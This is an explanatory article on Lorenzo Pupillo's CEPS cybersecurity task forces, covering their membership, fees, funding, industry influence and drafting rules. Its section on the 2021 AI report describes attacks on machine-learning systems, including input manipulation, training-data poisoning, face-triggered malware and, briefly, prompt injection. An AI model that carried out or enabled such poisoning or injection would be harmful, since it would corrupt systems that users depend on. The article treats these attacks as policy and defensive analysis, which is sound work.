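# Lorenzo Pupillo's Cybersecurity@CEPS initiative and its task forces

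## Pupillo, CEPS and the five task forces

Cybersecurity@CEPS is the cybersecurity programme of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. Lorenzo Pupillo, an Italian economist who spent most of his career at the telephone company Telecom Italia, has run it since January 2017. The programme works mainly through task forces, which are temporary groups of companies, officials, academics and civil society organisations. Each group meets several times and produces a published report with recommendations, chiefly to the European Union. Pupillo has coordinated five task forces, on subjects from software flaws to quantum computers. CEPS's rules do not require the members to agree, although people often describe the reports as consensus documents.

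### CEPS and the institutions it addresses

A think tank has no formal part in making EU law. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, amend the proposal and must both approve it. Like other think tanks, CEPS publishes analysis, brings officials together with the people a law will affect, and sometimes carries out studies for the Commission while a proposal is still in preparation.

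The fourth relevant body is ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, which does not vote on laws. The European Science-Media Hub's *Cybersecurity threats* (2026), an interview with a senior ENISA officer, describes the agency's job as helping European countries and critical sectors withstand cyberattacks.

CEPS states that as an institution it takes no position on European policy. The recommendations in a task force report are therefore not positions of CEPS, even when its name is on the cover.

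### From Bell Laboratories to Brussels

Pupillo worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey from 1990 to 1992, according to *Curriculum vitae Lorenzo Pupillo*. He modelled how customers choose a long-distance carrier and worked on price caps, the rules by which a regulator limits what a telephone company may charge. Both topics fall within telecommunications economics, which he had studied at the University of Pennsylvania.

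In September 1992 he moved to Telecom Italia, where he first worked in market research and strategy. After a year on secondment to the World Bank, he was an executive director in the company's public and regulatory affairs department from November 2004 to December 2016. He advised senior management on cybersecurity and internet policy, and managed the company's relations with the Commission, the OECD (the policy forum of mostly rich economies) and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. For twelve years he represented a telecoms operator to the kind of institution his task forces now advise. That experience is useful for bringing companies and officials together, but it is also a reason to read the industry views in the reports with some care.

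He joined CEPS the following month. He was still head of the initiative when he hosted its annual summit in November 2025, and Columbia Business School's biography *Lorenzo Pupillo*, online in mid-2026, gives him the same title. His role in the last months of 2026 is unconfirmed.

### Why a firm keeps quiet

Pupillo makes an economic argument for public policy on cybersecurity. In *EU Cybersecurity and the Paradox of Progress*, Pupillo (2018) gives the example of a firm that has suffered a data breach. If the firm discloses the breach, it alone bears the cost, while everyone benefits from better information. He calls this a market failure, in which each firm acts sensibly in its own interest but the firms together end up worse off than they need to be. CEPS adds on the initiative's page that the benefits are usually slow to arrive and that competitors share in them.

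Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that attackers break into one of ten firms. Disclosing the attack would cost that firm €500,000 in lost customers and legal fees, but the information would save each of the ten firms, including the one attacked, €100,000 by helping them avoid further attacks. The group would save €1 million, for a net gain of €500,000. But the attacked firm would lose €400,000 by disclosing, so it keeps quiet.

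Firms still have a reason to stay silent even if each expects to be breached. Suppose each of the ten firms suffers one breach over a decade. If all disclose, each pays €500,000 once and saves €100,000 from each of the ten disclosures, so each ends up €500,000 ahead. But a firm that stays silent while the other nine disclose saves €900,000 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a firm ends up €400,000 better off by staying silent than by disclosing. Economists call this free riding. If all ten firms reason this way, none of them discloses or gains anything.

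Pupillo suggested that legal liability and insurance might create better incentives, but did not explain how either should work. In the invented case, a penalty for silence would have to exceed €400,000. Alternatively, a single insurer covering all ten firms could reimburse the discloser's €500,000 and still save money, because each disclosure would reduce claims by up to €1 million.

This argument depends on the size of the saving and the cost. If the saving were only €40,000 per firm, disclosure would save the group €400,000 but cost €500,000. The ten firms together would then be better off with silence, and there would be no failure to correct. Pupillo's paper estimates neither figure, so although it gives a good reason to expect firms to disclose too little, it does not show how much disclosure the law should require.

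He also saw a collective action problem in ordinary precautions such as software updates, in which people invest too little because they can free ride on the care that others take. The WannaCry attack of 2017, he noted, hit more than 400,000 computers in over 150 countries, but not the millions whose owners had updated their software. He worried about software flaws too, because almost every product now contains software and few member states had a procedure for reporting flaws so that vendors could repair them before the details became public. CEPS had already set up its first task force on that subject.

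His more recent writing makes the case in terms of returns on investment. *Investing in cybersecurity for a secure and resilient digital future* (Pupillo and Polito, 2025) puts the annual damage from cyberattacks at about 3% of GDP in advanced economies, and looks for areas where spending on security would bring high returns and also benefit society. Carolina Polito, a CEPS researcher, has worked on both quantum task forces.

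### Variable geometry

If single firms lack the incentive to act for the rest, somebody has to bring them together with governments, and it matters who takes part. Pupillo and Polito call their answer "multistakeholderism with variable geometry", which is also the title of their chapter in *Global Internet Governance in Transition*, a volume Pupillo edited with Eli Noam. His CV lists the chapter as forthcoming in autumn 2023. "Multistakeholder" means bringing business, government, academia and civil society into one process. Telecom Italia (2014) had already set out the "variable geometry" part in a submission to NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance in São Paulo, when Pupillo was leading the company's work on the subject. The chapter came nine years later and with a co-author, so it may differ from what follows.

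Telecom Italia complained that although open meetings let everyone speak, there is "an important distinction between making your views known" and having them count. It also argued that a search for one framework to govern everything would end in the lowest common denominator. So it split the process in two. First, all stakeholders discuss the issues, and which institution should handle them, on an equal footing. Then the group suited to the issue leads in carrying out the decision: companies for technical standards, governments for human rights, and civil society for matters that concern particular communities.

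Giovanni Battista Amendola gave Telecom Italia's position in September 2014 at a workshop in Istanbul, for which the Internet Governance Forum (2014) published the live captions. He put cybersecurity among the issues that need the active involvement of governments, along with privacy and child protection. He left the terms on which networks connect to one another to the private sector, and telecoms operators have money at stake in those terms.

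A CEPS task force fits this scheme fairly well if treated as the discussion stage. Companies, researchers, officials and campaigners talk as equals, and the EU institutions and national governments then decide what to do with the recommendations. The scheme does not require participants to agree, and the remark about the lowest common denominator suggests some wariness of documents that everyone can sign.

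The most serious objection also came at the Istanbul workshop, from Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian professor speaking from the technical community. He said that linking stakeholders to problems means "somebody is acting like God", and that people should gravitate to the problems they care about. Amendola had just conceded that no authority could hand out the issues, and wanted to keep the process bottom-up. If so, it is unclear what the model adds beyond the observation that different people turn up for different things. The idea can also lead people to discount whole groups, as when an audience member said that civil society could hardly play a major role in cybersecurity. Pupillo read out a contribution by Mira Burri, who could not attend, on the World Trade Organization, where groups of willing countries go ahead with agreements and others may join later. Burri said that such groups move faster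 but can put those outside at a serious disadvantage.

In *Modello Quadriga per l'Internet Governance in Italia*, Pupillo presented an industry federation's plan for a stricter arrangement, an Italian body of twenty people, with five each from government, business, the technical community and civil society. Each group would choose its own representatives, and the chair would rotate. He compared the plan with a British advisory group of thirty, sixteen of them from the private sector. The government invited that group's members, and he wrote that it was not multistakeholder in the strict sense. In February 2017, a month after he joined CEPS, he was one of three first signatories of ISOC Italia's *Creazione di un organismo multistakeholder per l'Internet Governance in Italia*, which proposed a multistakeholder body to the Italian government.

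A CEPS task force would hardly meet that standard either, because CEPS recruits the participants rather than having each of the four constituencies elect a delegation. In *Strengthening the EU transition to a quantum-safe world*, Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues (2025) call their task force a multi-stakeholder platform, though only one of its thirty-one participants was a civil society organisation. This looser use of the term is fairly common in Brussels and is best read as meaning that several kinds of organisation attended.

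### The task forces, 2017 to 2025

Pupillo coordinated all five groups and was also a rapporteur, responsible for drafting the report, for the first three. In the table, "chair" is CEPS's title for the person who presided.

| Dates | Subject | Chair or coordinator | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 – April 2018 | Software vulnerability disclosure | Pupillo, coordinator | Who should look for flaws in software, and whom should they tell? |
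| March – June 2018 | EU cyber defence | Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, chair; Pupillo, coordinator | How can countries with separate and uneven defences work together? |
| March 2019 – May 2021 | Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity | Pupillo, chair and coordinator | How does machine learning change security, and how secure is it? |
| March – December 2023 | Quantum technologies | Pupillo, coordinator | What do quantum computers threaten, and how should Europe prepare? |
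| April – December 2025 | Transition to quantum-safe encryption | Pupillo, coordinator | Is the EU late, and should it set a deadline? |

The dates for the first two groups come from Pupillo's CV; those in the last two rows end with the report's publication. The first task force grew out of a workshop on the same subject that Pupillo chaired at CEPS in June 2017.

**Cyber defence.** De Hoop Scheffer was Secretary General of NATO from 2004 to 2009. His group started from CEPS's diagnosis that defenders are at a structural disadvantage against cross-border attacks, and that in Europe national governments hold the capabilities, some more than others. In February 2018, a month before the launch, Pupillo doubted that the EU could act through a single point of coordination while member states shared information only voluntarily, and thought that a European "cyber shield" might need a more federal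 solution. He favoured having one EU body assign responsibility for reacting to an attack and coordinate the emergency response, which member states would carry out. This was his personal view, not a finding of the group, but he later coordinated its work and helped draft its report. The difficulty is that the same governments that shared information only voluntarily would have to give the EU the power to coordinate their response.

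**Quantum technologies.** Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. *Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) treats the breaking of that encryption by a large quantum computer as the most important link between the two fields. It explains that the threat is manageable because quantum computers have an advantage only on certain classes of problem, and cryptographers can build encryption on others, which is called post-quantum cryptography. Its recommendations to EU institutions, member states, the private sector and researchers concern developing and deploying quantum-safe technologies.

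That group's brief had been much wider. CEPS's *Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity*, the task force's page, also asked how Europe could be at the forefront of the quantum revolution and how to recruit and keep cyber talent, and the last of the three meetings dealt with ethics. Two years later, CEPS had a separate task force on how to manage the change of encryption. Its *Strengthening the EU transition to a Quantum Safe World* lists more practical questions: whether the EU should name a cut-off date, whether it should follow the American timetable, and which sectors should go first.

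As of spring 2026, CEPS's list of task forces did not include a sixth one on cybersecurity. The only group listed with a 2026 start date concerns the EU's Apply AI Strategy. CEPS (2026) scheduled it to run from June 2026 to February 2027, with sessions on topics including the use of AI in government. It focuses on AI adoption, and Pupillo has no known role in it.

Since 2018, Pupillo has also organised the Cybersecurity@CEPS Summit, a regular event held between task forces. The 2025 summit was about whether geopolitical turmoil gave the EU an opportunity to lead. CEPS (2025) listed speakers from the Commission, ENISA and the EU's diplomatic service, the secretary general of NATO's parliamentary assembly, and policy staff from Google, Microsoft, SAP and Red Hat. It also acknowledged the event's outside supporters at the top of the agenda.

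## Who takes part and who pays

Three of the task force reports (2018, 2021 and 2025) end with a list of participants. The table below counts each organisation once, however many people it sent, and groups organisations by type rather than by the headings CEPS used. It excludes the chair, rapporteurs, advisers and invited speakers.

| Type of member | 2018, software flaws | 2021, artificial intelligence | 2025, quantum-safe encryption |
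|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Trade associations and technical bodies | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| EU institutions, agencies and programmes | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| National and intergovernmental bodies | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 36 | 30 |

These figures differ from those in the reports. *Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Varisco, 2018) lists eleven organisations under "Companies and European Organisations", but two of them are the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and Latvia's computer emergency response team. The summary of *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) gives seventeen private organisations, but the report lists eighteen. Seventeen is right without ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet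 domain names. The report also gives a total of eight EU institutions but lists seven.

In its 2025 summary, CEPS counts eleven "EU institutions and agencies", but its annex lists only ten under the matching heading, which brings the total to thirty participants instead of thirty-one. Three of the ten do not belong to the EU: the European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation, ETSI is a standards body whose members include many companies, and the BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office. A fourth, the Quantum Flagship, is an EU research programme, so the group was less official than the summary suggests.

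Companies made up about two-fifths of each group. The civil society share fell from 11% to 6% and then to 3%, while the number of participants from universities and research bodies rose from one to eight.

### The companies

Microsoft, which sells operating systems, cloud computing and security software, is the only company on all three lists. SAP, a maker of business software, took part in 2018 and 2021, as did ICANN and ETNO, the trade association of Europe's large telecoms operators. The consultancy Deloitte took part in 2021 and 2025. The other companies varied with the subject of the task force.

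The mix of sellers and buyers changed too. The 2021 group included several firms that sell security products, such as McAfee, F-Secure and Palo Alto Networks, but also two banks, an insurer and Visa, which mostly buy them. In 2025 Santander was the only bank. The others included the chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm, the network supplier Ericsson, the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, and Deloitte, EY and KPMG, which advise clients on technology and security. Sparkle, which operates international data cables, was long part of Telecom Italia, Pupillo's former employer.

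Under the rules in the 2025 CEPS report, members "provide input as independent experts". That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 list, in which five of the eight people from companies worked in public policy or government relations, at Mozilla, Cloudflare, Kaspersky, Microsoft and SAP. Such people often know the subject well, but their employers pay them to represent the company.

### Advisers and officials

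Each group also had an advisory board of four or five people. The 2018 board included Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, and Allan Friedman, a US government cybersecurity official. The 2025 board included the cryptographer Bart Preneel and a quantum specialist from the Danish foreign ministry. CEPS's printed rules cover the roles of the chair, members and rapporteurs but not the board, so the coordinator presumably decides what the board does. Three of the four advisers in 2021 wrote parts of the report. In 2025 CEPS named the board on the page that invited members to apply, which probably helped with recruiting.

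The later boards also included people from industry. IBM is on none of the three membership lists, but one of its researchers was an adviser in 2021 and another in 2025. The 2025 adviser, Michael Osborne, was chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, which sells help with the encryption change the group was discussing.

The status of officials is clearest in 2021. Pupillo and colleagues marked officials from five bodies as observers, who attended without being full members: the European Defence Agency, ENISA, the European Central Bank, NATO and a centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats. Monika Kopcheva, from the Council's secretariat, took part "in her own capacity". The officials from the Commission, the Parliament and three other bodies have no label beside their names.

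Kopcheva was also in the 2018 group, but neither that group's list nor the 2025 one has such marks for anyone. The 2025 report instead has a general statement that the recommendations do not represent the views of the members' institutions. ENISA's name in the annex therefore means that someone from ENISA took part, but it is not evidence that the agency agreed with anything.

Politicians can be more directly involved than officials. Marietje Schaake, then a member of the European Parliament, chaired the 2018 task force, and the only other person listed from the Parliament was her policy adviser.

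### What a place costs

Companies pay to take part. CEPS's *Registration form for Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity Task Force* lists the prices for the group that met in 2023.

| Participant | Fee |
|---|---|
| Large corporation | €5,000 |
| Corporate member of CEPS | €2,500 |
| Premium corporate member of CEPS | free |
| Small or medium-sized firm | €600 |
| Academics and civil society | €400 |
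| EU institutions and agencies | free |
| Other institutions | €1,000 |

CEPS confirmed a place only after receiving payment, though premium members had in effect already paid. CEPS's *Corporate membership* page lists premium membership at €30,000 a year plus VAT and ordinary corporate membership at €15,000.

Suppose thirty large companies join a task force at these prices. Ten have no CEPS membership and together pay €50,000. Ten are ordinary corporate members and together pay €25,000. The last ten are premium members and pay nothing extra, though their CEPS membership fees for the year total €300,000.

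Few companies are likely to buy premium membership for the task forces alone. It costs €15,000 more than ordinary membership and saves €2,500 per task force, so a company would have to join six in a year to recover the difference. CEPS as a whole finished three task forces in 2025 and had four others under way, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Premium members also get four private briefings a year, a speaker at CEPS's main annual event and the chance to organise an event with CEPS for free.

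CEPS referred applicants for the 2025 group to a prospectus and listed no prices on the page itself. Five of the group's eleven companies (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, Microsoft and Santander) are on CEPS's 2025 membership list, and one of the other six, Inveriant, is a start-up. If the 2023 prices still applied, total fees, including those from the universities and the civil society group, would have been roughly €29,000 to €45,000, depending on how many of the five were premium members and whether bodies such as ESA and the BSI paid. Companies would have paid about four-fifths or more of the total.

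That sum would probably not pay one researcher for a year, and this group had four rapporteurs and five meetings, so other money must have covered part of the cost. The same page invited enquiries from sponsors, without saying what a sponsor would pay or receive. In the acknowledgements to the final report, Pupillo thanks advisers, reviewers and speakers but no sponsor. There may not have been one, but a sponsor could easily have paid more than all the members' fees combined.

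The fee is small for a large company. *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025*, an article in *The Brussels Times*, reports on a study of companies and industry associations that each declare at least €1 million a year for EU lobbying. Their total came to nearly €382 million. A €5,000 task force place is at most half a per cent of each one's lobbying budget, so the fee is unlikely to deter them. CEPS could lose any one such fee without much harm.

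### Where CEPS's money comes from

The EU is CEPS's biggest source of income. In 2025, according to the chart in CEPS's annual report, research grants from the Commission provided 27.4% of income, and tenders and contracts from the EU institutions another 18.4%. Foundations provided 16.2%, membership fees 13.5%, projects for private organisations 11.7%, and event sponsorship and fees 6.9%. National governments and international institutions made up the rest. The text beside the chart gives slightly different figures of "just over 40%" for the EU and 10% for private projects. The chart does not list task forces separately.

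The three categories that contain most of the company money add up to 32.1%. The corporate share is probably lower, because the members include embassies, universities and regional governments. So CEPS depends more on the institutions it advises than on companies. This calls for a different kind of caution, because a think tank that wins much of its income from Commission grants and tenders has some incentive to stay on good terms with the Commission. Pupillo has led EU-funded studies.

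CEPS's financial overview gives shares of income but no total in euros. The European Policy Centre (EPC), also in Brussels, publishes both. Its total income in 2025 was €5,822,087, of which €986,031 came from membership fees.

The missing total makes it harder to judge CEPS's main financial safeguard, a rule that no member may contribute more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income. A premium fee of €30,000 would break that rule only if CEPS's income were below €1.2 million. Its EU grants alone were €1,288,017 in 2017, according to an old register entry republished on LobbyFacts. If total income were €10 million, for example, the limit would be €250,000, or more than eight premium memberships. The rule prevents one company from dominating CEPS's budget, but still lets a company pay for a good deal of work on a subject it cares about.

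The EU Transparency Register, in which organisations seeking to influence EU policy declare their interests, is not much help. In 2016 CEPS was declaring lobbying costs of less than €10,000. For 2017 it declared €1,125,000. For 2019 the figure in LobbyFacts' *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)* is €800,000 to €899,999, with a warning that it may be too high. CEPS's work is unlikely to have changed that much. The register covers indirect as well as direct influence, so a think tank can reasonably declare almost none of its work or nearly all of it. Since September 2021 think tanks have not had to give a figure.

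The old entry is more useful on access to the Commission. It lists 66 meetings with commissioners, their staff or the Commission's most senior officials between December 2014 and March 2020. Many were speeches and conferences, including Pupillo's cybersecurity summit in 2019.

### The case against industry-funded deliberation

None of the critics below discusses Pupillo's task forces by name. Some write about CEPS and others about think tanks or expert groups in general, so readers can only infer how far their criticism applies to his task forces.

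The most direct attack on CEPS is *Thinking allowed?* (2016) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group named CEPS as the think tank with the most recorded meetings with senior Commission officials, at least twenty in little more than a year. It mainly objected to paid access. CEPS offered corporate members the chance to meet EU decision-makers and contribute their views, and it held events with companies such as Shell and Telefónica. The group accepted that CEPS might not represent particular interests directly, but thought it definitely did so indirectly.

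A task force fits that description in some respects. A company pays €5,000 for several meetings with officials from the Commission, the Parliament and ENISA, and a chance to comment on recommendations addressed to them. The officials also hear from academics and other companies, sometimes competitors, which is better than a private meeting with a lobbyist, though a company can have private meetings as well.

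Another objection, made by Corporate Europe Observatory, is that members of some think tanks can help decide what the think tank works on. CEPS surveys its corporate members each year on research priorities and lets members commission research. Even without pressure, a programme that charges for places will tend to pick subjects that companies will pay for. Quantum-safe encryption has a whole industry behind it, while a group on spyware used against journalists, for example, might struggle to find ten paying firms. However, CEPS also has task forces on Ukrainian agriculture and on Europe's role in NATO, and it says it turns down donations that would compromise its independence in setting research priorities.

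Companies can also influence the outcome by choosing whom to fund. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, accepts that a think tank may believe every word of its analysis, but argues that technology companies fund such organisations because the analysis will generally suit them. ITIF, an American think tank that SOMO criticised, called this "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and said that it too had criticised large technology companies. Both could be right, since a company can fund people who already agree with it without changing anyone's mind. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The Lobby Network* (2021) argues that a wide network of think tanks and other third parties amplifies the industry's message. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found the same kind of network among those attending the Commission's public workshops on the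 Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms.

The closest case to Pupillo's groups is another CEPS task force on artificial intelligence, which Andrea Renda chaired. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were members of both CEPS and that task force. Renda had held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe while serving on the Commission's expert group on AI. He replied that Google had no part in selecting him and had never interfered in his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that money need not change anyone's view, because academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for such posts.

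According to the same article, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger was preparing a list of uses of AI that the Commission's expert group would call non-negotiable. He said industry representatives threatened to walk out if that word stayed in, and the red lines disappeared from the agenda. A company that leaves a CEPS task force has already paid, but it might not join the next one. Nobody has reported such a threat in one of Pupillo's groups.

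Civil society had a smaller share of CEPS's 2025 group than of two comparable European bodies. In the Commission's expert group, six of 56 members came from civil society, which a trade union representative called "very, very low". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) examined the European committee that writes technical standards for AI and found that 55% of its 143 members represented companies or consultancies. Civil society had 9%, according to Euronews (2025). CEPS's group had a smaller share of companies than that committee, but only one civil society organisation in thirty. The CEPS figure counts organisations and the others count people, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

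A company can easily spare a specialist for five meetings over eight months. A small campaign group would find that harder than paying the €400 fee, so the fee is probably not its main obstacle.

### How well CEPS's answers hold up

In a 2016 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, CEPS said its meetings with officials were interviews for research or public debates on its findings. It said this was not lobbying because it put forward no specific interest, and that it would have ticked a box for zero if the register had offered one. CEPS also points to its mix of funders, the independence of its researchers and the fact that it takes no positions on issues. It publishes the names of its members.

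The published lists are a strength, and Corporate Europe Observatory gave CEPS credit for them. They show that five of the companies in the 2025 group were also CEPS members, but not which members pay the premium fee or what each one pays for projects and sponsorship. Transparency is also not the same as independence, as Corporate Europe Observatory wrote about another think tank.

Having many funders protects CEPS as a whole better than it protects a single task force. No company comes close to controlling the institute's budget, but in a group of thirty, eleven companies may supply most of the fees. Companies with different businesses can also want the same thing. Microsoft and Quantinuum, for example, both gain if Europe takes the quantum threat seriously and spends money on it soon. A bank such as Santander has to pay for the new encryption, so its interests are more mixed.

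CEPS's lack of an institutional position is the weakest answer to the criticism, because a recommendation can suit the paying members whether or not CEPS endorses it.

The recommendations are a better test of the paying members' influence, and the evidence is mixed. In 2025 the group recommended that public administrations make full inventories of their encryption and require quantum-readiness in new purchases. That means work for consultancies and sales for vendors, though an inventory is a sensible first step regardless of who profits. In the same report, the group called for defence funding that favours European suppliers and reduces reliance on others. Microsoft, Intel and Qualcomm, which are all American, had little reason to want this. And in 2021 Pupillo and colleagues kept a recommendation to test AI systems for security risks before use, although some participants objected that testing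 every system would stifle innovation. So the paying members did not get everything they wanted. It is much harder to know whether the groups passed over ideas that no paying member had a reason to raise.

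## How a task force report is written

A CEPS task force starts from a prospectus and holds a series of meetings, mostly with invited speakers. The rapporteurs then write a draft, members comment on it, and CEPS publishes the report with its recommendations, sometimes with a disclaimer. Members can argue for their views at every stage, but the rapporteurs decide the final text.

### From prospectus to draft

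The prospectus lists the questions a task force will discuss and sometimes contains part of the answer. On the web page announcing the artificial intelligence group, Pupillo and colleagues promised to discuss "possible EU policy measures to ease the adoption of AI in cybersecurity". The first eleven recommendations of the final report appear under a heading with almost the same words. The group therefore assumed from the start that adoption should be made easier, which suited companies that sell AI security tools. Another question on the page, whether AI systems should have "kill switches", stayed open. In the report, Pupillo and colleagues thought such switches might be desirable but doubted that they were always feasible, because a driver who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car, for example, may have only a few seconds to react.

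The AI group met four times between September 2019 and January 2020 and continued online until March 2021. The first meeting reviewed the field, and the next two covered using AI as a defence and protecting AI itself. At the fourth, the group presented Commission officials with its evaluation of an EU checklist for trustworthy AI.

A later agenda, CEPS's *Task Force on Strengthening the EU Transition to a Quantum Safe World* (2025), sets out one day, 18 September 2025, in detail. The subject was public-key infrastructure, the system of digital certificates that browsers, for example, use to check that they have reached the right website.

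| Time | Session |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Opening by Pupillo |
| 10:20 | Certificates in government and on the internet |
| 11:20 | Digital identity and the digital wallet |
| 12:20 | Lunch |
| 13:20 | Denmark's experience, a research project, and a philosopher on "thinking through a software update" |
| 14:50 | Coffee |
| 15:00 | British and American experience |
| 16:00 | Discussion on the way forward |

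Speakers had four and a half hours, presumably including questions, and the closing discussion had thirty minutes. None of the eight confirmed speakers worked for a company in the group, and two sat on the group's advisory board. The American speaker was still unconfirmed, and the report lists no speaker from the US agency concerned.

The day looks more like a seminar than a negotiation. The agenda had no time for going through recommendations line by line, although the group may have done so at its four other meetings. Invited speakers can shape a chapter without joining the group. The day's talks clearly influenced the report's chapter on the public sector, which covers certificates, the digital wallet and the social side of the change.

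Members can also influence a report by commenting on the draft. In the 2025 report, CEPS thanks five people for "extensive comments". Four of them worked for Santander, Intel, Microsoft and Ericsson, and the fifth, Laima Jančiūtė, worked for the University of Amsterdam. Companies were a minority of the members, but their employees made up most of this group. Some of their comments may only have corrected technical errors, but commenting on drafts can give companies more influence than their share of the membership would suggest.

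The ten reviewers Pupillo thanked by name in 2021 were a more mixed group, including staff of Microsoft and Zurich Insurance, a Dutch researcher and at least two Commission officials. The Commission was also one of the bodies the report was meant to advise.

### What a member's name means

Under CEPS's rules, printed on the last page of the 2025 report, rapporteurs "conduct the research independently", decide which data are relevant and accurate, and write the final text. If members object to a figure, the rapporteurs may drop it or mention the concern. Reports "reflect members' views", but members need not agree, even broadly, on every recommendation. CEPS promises to mark any recommendation that "triggered significant dissent".

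In practice, the task forces follow the rules a little loosely. The rules describe rapporteurs as CEPS researchers, but Afonso Ferreira, a rapporteur in both 2021 and 2025, works for the French research agency CNRS. The rules also call for a separate chair to steer the meetings, but Pupillo was both chair and rapporteur.

If members have not reached consensus, a report can "reflect members' views" only in the sense that it draws on what they said. The disclaimer at the front supports this reading, since under it the recommendations may not be a common position of all members.

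If twelve of thirty members favoured a recommendation, fifteen had no opinion and three mildly disliked it, the rapporteurs could print it without a mark. The rules do not define "significant" or specify who judges it, so the absence of a mark means only that nobody's objection passed an unstated threshold. The absence of a mark on the 2025 call for defence funding that favours European suppliers therefore does not show that the group's American companies supported it.

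CEPS-ECMI's *Task Force on Asset Allocation in Europe* (2017) sets out older rules for a finance group that CEPS ran with the European Capital Markets Institute. These rules make the rapporteurs "solely responsible" for the content. The rapporteurs also draw up the recommendations, provided that members have discussed the subject enough in open debate. Members take part in a personal capacity and can comment on drafts, but they do not necessarily endorse the conclusions.

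The finance rules are clearer about who is responsible for the text, while the 2025 rules provide for more information about disagreement. CEPS could easily combine these features.

The 2018 report on software flaws reportedly presents its recommendations as agreed by the members. That would be a much stronger statement, and a reader could reasonably expect a member company to stand by the recommendations. But "agreed" might mean only that nobody at the meeting objected. The wording also does not carry over to the later reports.

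The 2021 AI report includes neither rules nor a disclaimer. Pupillo and colleagues attribute the recommendations to "the Task Force", but their footnotes record objections to four of them. A member's name in the report is therefore weaker evidence of support than the main text implies.

### AI as a defence and as a target

The AI report has seventeen recommendations, eleven on using AI for cybersecurity and six on protecting AI systems themselves.

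Pupillo and colleagues distinguish three defensive uses: keeping a system working when it receives faulty inputs, detecting attacks, and responding to them, for instance with decoy computers that adapt to an intruder's behaviour. In one of their examples, researchers at MIT and the University of California at San Diego trained a model on five years of data to recognise networks that repeatedly hijack internet addresses. Networks announce to one another which addresses they hold, and the protocol they use has no built-in check that an announcement is true, so a criminal network can claim someone else's addresses and receive the traffic meant for them. Legitimate announcements lasted two years on average, while hijackers' announcements lasted 50 days. The researchers also had to allow for false alarms, because honest operators sometimes make brief announcements by mistake or to block an attack.

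Attackers can use AI too. IBM's DeepLocker, for example, is malware that hides in an ordinary program, such as a videoconferencing app, until it recognises its target's face or voice. Pupillo and his co-authors left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

The other half of the report covers attacks on AI. In an input attack, someone alters what the system receives, for example by sticking a small piece of tape on a stop sign so that a car misreads it. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data from which the system learns. In one experiment on a system for setting drug doses, adding 8% false data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A software patch cannot fix these problems, because the fault lies in the training data or in a physical object such as the stop sign.

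An attacker may not need to make the system malfunction. French security experts imagined how someone could abuse a Covid contact-tracing app. A footballer's opponent leaves his phone beside the footballer's and then reports himself ill. The app, working as designed, tells the footballer to quarantine, and he misses the match.

Pupillo and colleagues concluded from such cases that defenders must treat a system's surroundings as part of what an attacker can exploit. That conclusion still holds, and it applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI assistant will read. They did not discuss this kind of attack, and most of their examples involve systems that classify images or data.

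Systems that keep learning after release are the hardest to test. If a system accepts ten different inputs and never changes, ten tests cover every case. But if it learns from each input, its answer can depend on everything that came before, and there are 100,000 possible sequences of just five inputs. In its section, the security company F-Secure therefore recommends constant monitoring, with the option of returning the system to an earlier state.

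### The main proposals

Pupillo and colleagues wanted standards and certificates to aim for reliable AI rather than "trustworthy" AI, the EU's preferred term. The argument comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher on the advisory board, who defines trust as handing over a task without supervising it. That is reasonable only if the other party's past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour. An AI system's record is a poor guide, because an attacker may have planted a fault that has yet to take effect, and nobody can test every possible distortion of the inputs. Taddeo therefore argues that users should delegate tasks to AI but keep control, which she calls relying on it.

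The paper suggested three ways for organisations to do so: developing models and test data in-house, training systems against simulated attacks, and running a clone of the system in a controlled environment as a benchmark. If the working system starts to behave differently from the clone, something may be wrong.

This dispute is partly about wording, since the Commission's 2020 White Paper had already listed human oversight and robustness among its possible requirements for high-risk AI. The practical advice also has gaps. A clone copies any fault planted during training, so comparing a system with its clone catches only later changes. Human control is also weaker than it sounds because of what the authors call a "half-automation problem", in which people supervising an almost automatic system stop paying attention.

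The advice to develop models in-house is now largely out of date. Many organisations rent general-purpose models from a few large developers and cannot clone them because they do not have the parameters. Testing against simulated attacks and continuous monitoring still make sense.

The proposal to limit openness is aimed at researchers' practice of publishing code and models for anyone to use. An attacker with access to a model can more easily work out which inputs will fool it. Pupillo and colleagues suggested that researchers check for possible misuse before publishing. They also considered a publication delay modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a software flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before releasing the details.

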